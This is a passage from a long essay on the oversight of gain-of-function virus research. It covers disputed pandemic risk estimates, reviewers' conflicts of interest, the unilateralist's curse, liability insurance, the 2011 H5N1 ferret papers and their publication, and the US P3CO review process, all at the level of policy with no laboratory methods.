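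Fouchier replied that researchers in 1977 worked with little containment and tested flu strains on people, so the episode does not show that a virus escaped from a modern level 3 laboratory. That is fair, so 1977 is a poor guide to how often accidents happen now. It is better evidence of how far such a virus can spread, because a flu virus that researchers had preserved reached the whole world. It also shows that an escape can go unacknowledged for decades. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied an accident, Western scientists avoided the subject to protect cooperation during the Cold War, and most experts accepted the laboratory explanation only around 2009. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, so that pandemic cannot establish the accident rate either.

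### What the experiments could contribute

Research that carries a substantial risk might still be worth doing if it prevented something worse. Supporters expect the most immediate benefits in surveillance and vaccine planning, because birds and pigs carry too many flu strains for health officials to prepare for all of them. The CDC has already used results from this research to decide which strains deserve attention. It sent teams to Cambodia after finding that H5N1 there had changes identified in ferret experiments, and its scientists treated similar markers in another bird flu, H7N9, as evidence that it posed an immediate threat.

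Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knows whether these were good decisions, because nobody has identified a pandemic flu strain before it caused a pandemic. The 2009 pandemic virus lacked one of the best-known warning signs and still killed at least 100,000 people. Officials who relied on that sign might have ranked the virus as a low priority. Some countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccines before the ferret experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no change in preparations afterward.

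The benefit to basic knowledge is harder to dismiss. Some flu experts had doubted that H5N1 was a serious pandemic threat, and only an experiment that produced a version able to spread between mammals could prove that such a version was possible. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted this but added that the result didn't settle whether a version could spread between humans.

Fouchier's argument that the experiments are safe weakens his argument that they help surveillance. He argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered the case in which only one in four such viruses would be dangerous to humans. The risk would then fall to a quarter of their estimate, a level they still considered exceptionally high, but three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false alarms. Fouchier maintained that ferrets can reveal general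 principles of airborne spread, much as mice do in immunology, provided that researchers check the results before applying them to people. This is a sensible defense of the experiments as basic research, but the benefit it describes falls well short of an early warning system.

Critics also say the experiments should compete with other uses of the same money. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted funders to compare them with safer flu research, better surveillance and work on treatments. They argued that the prospect of unforeseen discoveries does not favor the dangerous option, because safer research produces those too. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) based a stricter rule on the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics. They would allow experiments that risk human life only if the benefits are large enough and no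 safer method could provide them. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, Lipsitch and his co-authors acknowledge that such codes were written for research on human subjects. Still, it would be odd to give bystanders, who never agreed to take part, less protection than volunteers.

Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain-of-function research?*, concluded that the expected benefits of gain-of-function research had not yet materialized. But six years is a short time for basic research to prove useful. Safer substitutes, such as experiments on weakened strains, may also give the wrong answer about dangerous strains, because a finding about one flu strain may not hold for another.

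### The government's risk-benefit study

NIH commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to assess the risks and benefits independently. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, helped design the study and used the results in its May 2016 recommendations. The firm had eight months to cover modified influenza viruses and coronaviruses, and its report ran to about a thousand pages. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) examines only the chapter on accidents. In it, Klotz complained that outsiders had less than a month to comment before the board met.

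In a 2016 presentation, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, the study's leader, Casagrande, described the assessment of accidents as quantitative and the assessment of theft and misuse as semi-quantitative, but used neither term for the assessment of benefits. The risks and benefits had no common unit, so nobody could subtract one from the other.

Misuse is harder to quantify than accidents because scientists have very rarely used microbes from their own laboratories to hurt people, while accident records, though patchy, contain hundreds of cases. The chance that someone will copy a dangerous virus from a published paper also depends on the skills and intentions of people nobody has identified. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted the government to estimate the risk of misuse but left it out of their own calculation, so their total is too low by an unknown amount.

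The study measured how much riskier work on a modified virus was than work on the natural one, so it was not designed to determine whether a laboratory would cause a pandemic once in 1,000 years or once in 33 billion. The measured difference also depends on which virus is used as the baseline. Casagrande later discussed using the 1918 pandemic flu virus, which killed tens of millions of people. A modified strain might add little risk compared with that virus, even if it would add a great deal compared with an ordinary seasonal flu.

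### Deciding without an agreed number

The two estimates are too far apart for a midpoint to be useful. Suppose an official thinks Fouchier is 99% likely to be right and Lipsitch and Inglesby 1% likely. The expected toll is then 1% of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure, or 20 to 14,000 deaths per laboratory-year, and Fouchier's estimate adds almost nothing to it. To call the risk negligible, the official would have to be nearly certain of Fouchier's whole calculation. The accidents of 2014 are a good reason to be less certain, since his calculation doesn't account for mislabeled samples.

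Small chances of a benefit also count. One chance in 10,000 of preventing a pandemic that would kill 17 million people would save about 1,700 lives on average, which is close to the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of expected deaths per laboratory-year. Nobody could detect a benefit that small in practice. The case against the experiments therefore depends heavily on whether safer research could provide most of the same benefit.

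Better data would narrow the disagreement somewhat. Regular blood tests would detect infections without symptoms among staff, and accident reports that included hours worked would let analysts calculate the number of accidents per hour. But researchers can't measure how deadly a new virus would be in people before they make it, and they couldn't do so safely afterward.

One can accept that some experiments could harm people far from the laboratory without accepting Lipsitch and Inglesby's numbers. Fouchier wanted the research to resume only in laboratories with precautions comparable to his, so someone has to check those precautions. That person will also have to choose between factors of 10 and 100 with little evidence for either. Fouchier, who disclosed that the European Union and NIH funded his work in this field, made choices that favored resuming it. Lipsitch and Inglesby, who wanted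 the pause, chose a range with a very high upper end. Both sides published their arithmetic, so anyone can redo it with different assumptions, but a university committee or a funding agency can make the same kind of guess without stating a number.

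## Why those who decide may judge their own research too favourably

A reviewer who has to choose between a factor of 10 and a factor of 100, with little evidence for either, can pick the convenient one without being dishonest. Critics of self-regulation give three reasons why the choice would tend to favor the experiment. First, strangers bear most of the risk. Second, the people who decide often gain by approving it. Third, where any of several groups can go ahead alone, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Removing conflicts of interest would not necessarily solve this last problem, because it would remain even if nobody had anything to gain.

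### Strangers bear most of the risk

A virologist who publishes a striking result gets credit for the paper and a better chance of the next grant, but if the research caused an epidemic, most of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision to do it. Economists call such harm an externality.

This has already happened on a small scale. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock, escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright, in southern England, because of badly maintained drains. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent. Governments paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food.

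The same problem can distort grant decisions. Reviewers compare proposals by scientific merit and cost. If a dangerous experiment and a safe one look equally promising and cost the same, they look like equally good value, even though the public bears the added risk of the dangerous one. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), described this as an implicit public subsidy for risky research.

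But the benefits of research also go mostly to strangers. A virologist whose work leads to a vaccine helps millions of people who will never pay for that work, which is a large part of the case for funding science through taxes. So we can't tell from economic theory alone whether scientists will do too much dangerous research or too little. Farquhar and colleagues answer that funders already give some credit for benefits to society, but have much less developed methods for counting risks to the public. That seems right, since applicants have much more reason to describe a vaccine their work might lead to than an epidemic it might cause.

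As *Gain-of-Function Research* points out, people commonly mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size, which isn't obviously irrational. A scientist who expects to share in the gains will probably give losses less weight than a bystander would.

The usual reply is that laboratory staff are exposed first. This is partly right, because a worker who avoids infection protects everyone else. But self-interest justifies only as much effort as the worker's own health is worth. If a pandemic killed 17 million people, the ten with access to a laboratory like Fouchier's would make up less than one in a million of the dead, even if all ten died. Yet Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that safety regulations in many countries concentrate on laboratory workers. This made sense when nearly all the danger was to them.

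### What researchers, universities and agencies stand to gain

Researchers' conflict of interest is mostly about their careers. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) notes that "tenure is seldom granted for papers the authors refrain from publishing". Someone who has spent 15 years learning to work with one family of viruses also can't easily switch subjects when a reviewer rejects their work. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) described it as natural, and practically obligatory in such a competitive field, for flu researchers to defend their own position when critics challenged them.

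Competition also deprives researchers of advice. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argues in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) that scientists keep their plans secret for fear that a rival will publish first, so their peers can object only after the experiment is over. He and his colleagues instead consulted experts from several fields before publishing his own most worrying idea, a way of spreading engineered genes through wild populations.

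It is less clear how many virologists have a personal stake in the dangerous experiments. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers and a critic of the research, told a Senate hearing in 2022 that such experiments made up less than 1% of virology (U.S. Senate, *Revisiting Gain of Function Research*, 2023). Steven Quay, the head of a drug company, told the same hearing that a ban could not be achieved because of the vested interests of "literally the entire virology community". If both are right, most virologists must be defending experiments they will never do, perhaps because they expect the restrictions to spread to their own work, which is roughly what Goodrum and colleagues fear.

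A university benefits from the research it reviews, because its researchers' grants bring in overhead payments and it shares the credit for their discoveries. It also pays for most of its biosafety staff, so a thorough review costs money, and a refusal may lose it a grant. Its committee members are the applicant's colleagues, and some will have their own proposals before the committee next year. Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) complain in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* that federal oversight either trusts institutions to do their duty without checking or threatens them with punishment.

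Threats can make a university too strict, as the University of Pittsburgh seems to have been with Seema Lakdawala's weakened viruses. An institution will probably lean toward whichever mistake harms it less, and for most pathogen research, a wrong approval has seldom harmed the university that gave it.

The funding agency's interest is harder to identify. It loses nothing by refusing one grant, because it will spend its budget anyway and has far more applicants than money, but it has a stake in the wider program. Officials who have told Congress for years that a line of research protects the public would have to admit a mistake if they declared it too dangerous. NIH's position is especially awkward because it also runs its own laboratories.

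Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, regarded employment by the funding agency, or by its parent or sister agencies, as an institutional conflict of interest. They wanted most members of the federal review panel to be free of this conflict, though they accepted that full independence might be impractical. Ebright went further and asked senators to assign the review to a single agency that neither performs nor funds research.

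Conflicts of interest matter more when few experts have no connection to the applicant. According to *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, applying the American criteria takes a working knowledge of how the particular microbe causes disease, and both NIH-funded researchers and NIH's own policy office have reportedly struggled to apply them consistently. If only a dozen or so laboratories do the riskiest work, the people who understand a proposal best have probably trained or collaborated with the applicant, or competed for the same grants.

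Even competitors, who gain when a rival fails, have a reason not to call the rival's experiment too dangerous, because doing so helps to set a standard that will apply to their own next proposal. It is safer for them to criticise the science as dull. Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014), in *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, compare scientists to other special interest groups that like to regulate themselves, and warn that funders will lose public trust if they fill review panels with people from the field under review. They recommend including other disciplines, such as their own field of political science.

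Concern for reputation partly offsets these biases. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that the personal consequences for a scientist whose experiment seriously harmed the public would be bad enough to deter recklessness. That may well be true, but most of the worry is about honest overconfidence. The prospect of disgrace won't deter someone who sincerely believes that an accident will happen once in 33 billion years. Disgrace also requires people to find out who was responsible, and after the 1977 flu pandemic most experts took about 30 years to accept that there had been an accident.

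Outsiders have biases too. A regulator who approves an experiment that starts an epidemic will face an inquiry, but if the regulator blocks a useful experiment, nobody will identify the patients who died as a result. Goodrum and colleagues worry that legislators will act out of fear. Lewis and colleagues, who take the dangers of publication seriously, also warn that excessive secrecy can hold back people trying to prepare defenses. Replacing insiders with outsiders may therefore mean that experiments are refused too readily instead of approved too readily. That would be a bad change for most virology, but it could be a good one for the handful of experiments that might start a pandemic, because a single wrong approval could do more harm than a great many wrong refusals.

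### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England. Many other people could have done so and had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the story to illustrate a problem that can arise even among well-intentioned people. If any member of a group can take a step that affects everybody, the step will happen whenever the most optimistic member favours it.

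Their model assumes that all members want only what is best for everyone. Each member estimates the value of a project, and the estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Members go ahead if their own estimate is above zero. Suppose the project would in fact do more harm than good, and each of n groups has a probability p of mistakenly thinking it worthwhile. One group avoids the mistake with probability 1 − p, and all n groups avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore:

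1 − (1 − p)^n

If each group independently has a 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 40% with ten groups and 64% with twenty, although no group has become more careless. Bostrom and colleagues give an example with larger errors, in which one member acting alone would wrongly approve a harmful project about 16% of the time. With four members, the chance that at least one approves it is about half. Adding people to a group usually makes their average estimate more accurate, but it also pushes up the highest estimate, and whether the project goes ahead depends on the highest estimate.

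The formula assumes independent errors, meaning that one group's mistake is no evidence of whether another group will make it. That can't be quite true of virologists, who train in one another's laboratories and read the same papers. If their errors were identical, ten groups would be no more likely to go ahead than one, and the 40% would fall to 5%. The right figure for a small field is presumably somewhere between. Shared errors reduce this risk, but people with the same blind spot can't correct it by consulting each other.

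The formula also assumes that each group can act alone. An American virologist who needs an NIH grant can't act alone, because the university and the agency can each refuse. The curse applies more directly to a privately funded laboratory, or to publication, since one paper is enough to make a method public. It can also arise between countries. *Dual use and gain-of-function research* (Giordano and DiEuliis, 2025) notes that American restrictions cannot bind other nations and may give rivals an opportunity.

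Layers of review also depend on reviewers making independent errors. Suppose five reviewers each have an even chance of missing the flaw in a dangerous project. If they judge it independently, all five will miss the flaw about 3% of the time. If they all rely on the applicant's prediction of what the virus will do, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance that all five miss the flaw could be close to 50%. A sixth reviewer who relied on the same prediction would add very little.

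More vetoes also mean more mistaken refusals. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any member can block a project, because the most pessimistic member then decides. If each reviewer has an independent 5% chance of rejecting a good project, five reviewers will block it 23% of the time and ten will block it 40% of the time. A country can have too many vetoes over a publicly funded laboratory and hardly any over a private one.

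One remedy is for the groups to share what they know before anyone acts. Each can also demand a more favorable estimate than it would if it were the only one able to act. A third option is to let the majority decide, which in theory greatly reduces the risk of error. If ten groups each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly favoring the project, the chance that six or more will do so is about three in a million. Bostrom and colleagues cite the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 as an example of scientists waiting for a joint decision on something each laboratory could have done by itself.

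Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to carry out a project leaves out anyone who considered it earlier, thought it a bad idea and never acquired the skills. A panel of specialists in altering dangerous viruses has this defect. Most of its members presumably entered the field because they thought the work worth doing, so their agreement that it is worth doing is weaker evidence than it seems.

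*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on an internet forum, objects that lone dissenters have done a great deal of good, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the 19th-century doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might well have been worse if everyone had always conformed, although they suspect that people remember the successful mavericks better than the unsuccessful ones. A more useful reply for virology is that some mistakes can be undone, as doctors could have stopped washing their hands if Semmelweis had been wrong.

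Armstrong draws the line in much the same place. He argues that a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if a computer has flagged possible side effects, because later stages of testing exist to catch them. Society can usually absorb individual misjudgments like this. His exceptions include small chances of enormous harm, such as those from flu gain-of-function research. Data on such risks are so scarce that estimates depend heavily on the model and vary wildly from person to person. Fouchier's estimate and his critics' differ 40 million-fold, which illustrates how far off an optimist's estimate can be.

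### Making laboratories pay for the risk

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would leave scientists in charge of choosing experiments but make risky projects more expensive. An independent assessor would estimate the expected damage from a risky project, and the grant would have to cover that amount. Suppose two flu projects look equally promising and each needs $1 million, but one carries an expected $500,000 of harm to the public. Reviewers would then compare a $1 million project with a $1.5 million one. The riskier project would have to be more promising to win, and its leader would have a reason to look for a safer method. Nobody would need to quantify the benefits, which the government's own study had failed to do. The government would increase research budgets so that the new charges didn't shrink science as a whole.

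Insurance is one way to price the risk. A new law would make laboratories strictly liable, so that victims could claim compensation without proving negligence. It would also make insurance compulsory, because a university could not pay for a major epidemic it caused, and a defendant that would already lose everything has no financial reason to prevent further damage. An insurer that set the premium too low would lose its own money, so it would have a better incentive to estimate the risk accurately than either side has had in the argument over flu research. Esvelt made a similar recommendation to the Senate in 2022, covering human-caused events that lead to more than a million American casualties.

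Universities may already be liable to some degree. Gerald Epstein, who helped write the guidance behind the federal P3CO review, discussed this in Undark's *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic*. A university could argue in court that it had followed accepted standards of care, but Epstein thought it could hardly claim that a pandemic caused by a pandemic agent was unforeseen.

As of 2017, Farquhar and colleagues found no functioning market for such insurance. Fire insurance works because few customers' houses burn down in any year, and the other customers' premiums cover the losses. A severe pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people and bankrupt even the largest reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. An insurer would also struggle to recover the cost of modeling the risk, because it would have so few laboratories to sell to. And it would have to pay only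 if a court traced the outbreak to a laboratory. No court could easily do that for COVID-19, and tracing an attack to the paper that inspired it would be even harder.

When insurers compete, a laboratory will want the cheapest policy, which may come from the company that has most underestimated the risk. Farquhar and colleagues expect experienced insurers to allow for this. They are more concerned that laboratories will hide accidents to keep their premiums down, so they suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums after an accident report. A large deductible would still give laboratories a reason to be careful.

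The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made the operators of private reactors liable for accidents and required them to buy as much insurance as the market offered. Under later amendments, the industry must share more than $10 billion of further costs, though companies don't have to set the money aside beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues would also accept a cap on what laboratories owe, with regulators responsible for the most extreme risks.

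Under a cap, the public would still bear almost all of the worst damage. If each death counts as $10 million, roughly the value American regulators use, a pandemic that killed 17 million people would cost $170 trillion. Insurance capped at $10 billion would cover less than 0.01% of that. Yet even the premium for capped insurance might change behavior. An insurer would expect to pay out between $1 million and $10 million per laboratory each year if it used Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of the chance that a laboratory starts a pandemic, but at most about 30 cents if it used Fouchier's.

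Instead of relying on insurance, the government could commission the estimate and charge laboratories directly. No court would have to trace an outbreak, and the charge could include the risk of misuse, which Gryphon Scientific judged to be at least as large as the risk of accidents. But without a cap, the choice of estimate would practically decide whether the research went ahead. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, would mean charging each laboratory $20 billion a year, about two-thirds of NIH's annual spending as Smith and Kamradt-Scott reported it in 2014. Fouchier's figure, even combined with the worst death toll, would mean about $500,000. The government's assessors would have none of their own money at stake, and Farquhar and colleagues expect interested parties to pressure them.

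## The 2011 bird flu experiments and the decision to publish them

Between September 2011 and January 2013, two flu experiments tested every form of self-regulation. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's, based in Wisconsin and Tokyo, wanted to know whether H5N1 bird flu could evolve to spread through the air between mammals. Each group produced a virus that spread this way between ferrets. NIH paid for both projects through its infectious disease institute, which Anthony Fauci directed.

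Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. He called it "very bad news" and described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. None of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air died (Enemark, 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*), but nobody knew what it would do to people.

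### Who had reviewed the work, and for what

Many people had looked at Fouchier's experiment before he did it. The health minister listed them for parliament in February 2012, in the Dutch government's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012). Fouchier's department had discussed the plan, as had the hospital's biosafety officer and facility managers. NIH and its parent department had assessed the proposal with outside experts, and CDC inspectors had visited the laboratory, most recently in February 2011. The Dutch environment ministry had issued a permit for genetic modification after taking expert advice. But the minister said that the permit decision concerned only safety, and that officials had not considered whether the experiment was desirable or should be published.

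Nobody else was clearly responsible for those questions. The United States had no general policy on research that might create a pandemic pathogen. NSABB had proposed a review process for dual-use research in 2007, but the government had not formally responded by late 2011, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. In September 2012 the Dutch government admitted that it had no policy for such research at the application stage, during the work or at publication.

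Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, published in 2007. Koos van der Bruggen, who helped develop the code, said in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that Fouchier had used it when starting the project and believed he was following it. The code was meant to make scientists think about misuse but didn't specify which experiments were acceptable, so a conscientious researcher could consult it and still reach the conclusion he had hoped for.

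### The advice to withhold details, and the pause

Fouchier sent his paper to Science, and Kawaoka sent his to Nature. Accounts differ on how the papers reached NSABB. Enemark writes that the editors of Science referred Fouchier's paper to NIH, which passed it to the board. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who served on the board, recalls in *H5N1* that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department. By either account, the board's review began after the experiments were over.

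In 2005, NSABB agreed to the publication of research on the virus that caused the 1918 flu pandemic. But in December 2011 it unanimously advised the journals to publish only the general conclusions of the bird flu papers and leave out the methods and other details that would help someone repeat the work. In a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), its members called the advice unprecedented in the life sciences and compared the moment to Asilomar. Since most of the members were scientists, their unanimity is good evidence that scientists don't always side with their colleagues.

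The advice was not binding (NIH, *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research*, 2011), but the researchers accepted it under protest. *Science* agreed on condition that the government write a plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them (Holtcamp, *One Study, Two Paths*, 2012).

On January 20, 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on trying to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals and on experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. They later extended the pause, and a year after it began, 40 researchers declared it over. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that three leading flu researchers had already argued that some countries had met the conditions for resuming.

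The pause lasted about six times as long as the researchers had promised, which is to their credit. However, they set its terms and decided when it ended. Both groups also already had the results they wanted to publish, so stopping was less of a sacrifice than it would have been a year or two earlier.

### Why redaction failed

Publishing the papers in redacted form would work only if somebody could send the full versions to flu researchers and health officials around the world while keeping them from everyone else. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva to consider this, including people directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. Nobody had decided who would qualify for the full versions, who would choose the recipients or how so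 many people in so many countries would keep the details secret. Some participants added that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing details, because the methods were not new.

American rules made the plan even harder to carry out. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, a 1985 presidential directive allowed only two options for fundamental research, open publication or classification. Classification was impractical because the scientists had worked in unclassified laboratories. Export controls would have applied to any results withheld from publication. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* concludes that those controls would have blocked the information from health officials abroad, the people most likely to need it.

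In 2011 WHO's member countries had agreed to share flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. Enemark writes that Francis Collins, NIH's director, warned NSABB that withholding the results could also endanger this agreement. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks might reasonably have asked why they should send samples to laboratories that kept the findings from them.

Ken Berns, a member of NSABB, told Holtcamp that there was no good international way to distribute the details and "no agency was willing to take it on". When the board reconsidered the papers, its preferred option was therefore unavailable, and its members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

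Enemark later suggested a permit that would let authors send their full findings to a list of named recipients. This would solve part of the problem, but he also proposed sending them to the diplomats of every country in the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons. The findings would be unlikely to stay secret for long after that.

### The closed meeting of March 2012

NSABB members, including Michael Imperiale, met behind closed doors in Bethesda on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions of both papers. Undark reported that a foreign government had considered one of the drafts too risky to send by post or email. The members questioned the authors, heard from flu and security experts, and received a classified briefing.

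Collins and Fauci both argued for publication. Fauci headed the institute that had funded the experiments, and his office also made him a non-voting member of the board.

The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's, subject to some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) shows that members disagreed about what Fouchier had made, although they had all read the same manuscript and been able to question him. The majority thought his virus did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the paper would not help an attacker in the near term. The minority thought the virus spread as he had claimed and appeared as harmful as the natural strain it came from.

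They also disagreed about how much the results would help flu surveillance. The minority doubted that existing surveillance could detect a highly transmissible flu before it had spread, and worried that officials would look for the mutations found in the experiments and miss more important ones.

Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH about two weeks later that its staff had planned a one-sided meeting. He wrote that the agenda "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* from CIDRAP, the center he directs. He also called the security briefing "useless". Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government, denied steering it toward a "right answer", according to 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity boards decision on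 bird flu studies* (2012). CIDRAP reported that she also said Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance.

Because the meeting was closed, outsiders cannot easily tell who was right. But even if Patterson's staff were completely fair, NIH had too many roles. It had paid for the research, its staff organized the meeting, and its director argued for publication. On April 20, Collins announced that he and the health secretary accepted the board's advice.

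Imperiale found the public health case for publishing persuasive, but the decision was hard for him. Afterward he sat exhausted in an empty part of the airport and wondered what would happen if something went wrong. If the board made a mistake, carelessness was probably not the reason.

### The Dutch export license

Nature published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2, 2012. Fouchier's took longer because the Dutch government intervened under European Union export rules. These rules require a license to send certain technology with military uses outside the EU, and the controlled items include highly dangerous bird flu viruses. Basic research and information that is already public are exempt. No European government had ever applied the rules to a scientific manuscript, but Dutch officials had no other legal means of weighing the risks of publication.

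Fouchier at first planned to publish without a license. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the license on April 27. Bleker (2012), the state secretary responsible, told parliament in a short letter, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, that he had taken into account NSABB's advice and the American decision to follow it. The Dutch review was therefore not fully independent, since any mistake at the meeting in Bethesda could have affected it too. Science published the paper on June 22.

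Fouchier's employer, Erasmus MC, challenged the requirement in court. His lawyer argued that the methods were already well known and that the work was basic research. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It found that the study went beyond known methods, and it treated Science's willingness to publish the results as a sign that they were new. It also found that making an airborne virus was a practical aim, and that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work counted as basic.

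In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. Fouchier had asked for a license and received one, so the courts had nothing to remedy. The judges did not decide whether he had needed it. Van der Bruggen expected Dutch scientists to keep applying for licenses anyway.

The Dutch government's power to require a license for sending a manuscript abroad was the strongest that anyone used in the affair, but it was poorly suited to the problem. It did not cover whether a laboratory should do the experiment. Van der Bruggen pointed out that a paper in a Dutch journal might formally need no license, even though people worldwide could read it within minutes.

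### What a journal can check

Editors can check whether a result is new and well supported, ask authors to describe their safety measures, and consult security experts. The special review that Science and Nature gave these papers shows that this can work, at least at large journals when an author has already announced an alarming result.

Most journals were less prepared. Holtcamp describes a survey of 400 life science journals. Of the 155 that replied, only about 12 (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual-use".

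Editors seldom have the security clearance to learn what governments know about potential attackers, and scientific referees may be no better informed. A journal also can't stop researchers from taking a rejected paper to a more willing editor, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse. The government may also fail to stop publication. In 2005 the US health department asked a leading journal not to publish a paper on how terrorists might poison the milk supply, but the journal published it.

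Editors also have their own reasons to publish, since important papers build a journal's reputation. Nature's editor said that he and his colleagues were "delighted" by the board's vote, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. He had argued from the start that flu researchers needed the full details to protect public health, and he may well have been right. But it is awkward to rely on editors as the last safeguard when they want to publish the paper.

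### Whether the system worked

There is a respectable case that self-regulation worked. People noticed the danger before the details were public, and the researchers stopped work while others debated it. NSABB was willing to offend the field in December and to change its mind in March after hearing new evidence. No one accused Fouchier of breaking a safety rule, and the board found that both groups had worked under rigorous biosafety conditions. The government issued a policy for reviewing dual-use research on the first day of the March meeting.

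All this deliberation came too late, because the viruses already existed. NSABB wrote that reviewers should identify such problems early in the research, not when a manuscript is ready for publication. By the time it met, it could influence only who read about the experiments. Van der Bruggen said in the researchers' defense that their success had surprised them. But NIH had paid Fouchier to find out whether H5N1 could become airborne, so somebody could have asked beforehand what to do if it could.

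An earlier review might not have stopped the work, because NIH thought the research important and two-thirds of NSABB's voting members were willing to publish even the more alarming paper. The affair is therefore stronger evidence for reviewing experiments sooner than for taking the decision away from NIH, although the March meeting is a fair reason to want both.

Even a review that approved the experiments could have made them safer. Ehrlich wanted funders to ask researchers at the proposal stage to consider less risky designs. Kawaoka had used less virulent strains than Fouchier, and even the six members who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper accepted publication of Kawaoka's. A reviewer could have asked Fouchier to use a milder strain too. He might have replied that it would give a less reliable answer, and they could have settled the matter before he made the virus.

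## How funding agencies reviewed their own grants

In 2013, the year flu researchers ended their voluntary pause, NIH awarded two more grants for work on dangerous bird flu. A government pause affected both grants the following year. In October 2014, after accidents that summer with anthrax, flu and smallpox, the White House stopped new federal funding for certain experiments on flu, SARS and MERS, a coronavirus disease with a death rate of about 35%. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. The White House also asked researchers doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever was paying for it.

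NIH identified 21 projects that included such experiments. Fauci's institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), had most of the responsibility. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIAID sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about work it thought the pause covered.

The pause lasted just over three years. In 2016 NSABB advised the government to have experts from several disciplines review the riskiest proposals before anyone funded them. In December 2017 NIH's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), adopted such a review, called P3CO, and the pause ended. No other department adopted one.

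### How P3CO worked

NIAID reviewed proposals in two steps before anyone outside the agency saw them. First, program officers, who manage grants, looked for proposals that might create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Under NIAID's written procedure, they were to "err on the side of inclusion". A committee of NIAID staff and leaders then decided whether to refer the proposal to HHS.

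At HHS, a group of officials whose names the department kept confidential judged the proposal against eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well. Their recommendation was not binding. NIAID made the final decision, wrote any new conditions into the grant and checked that the researchers followed them.

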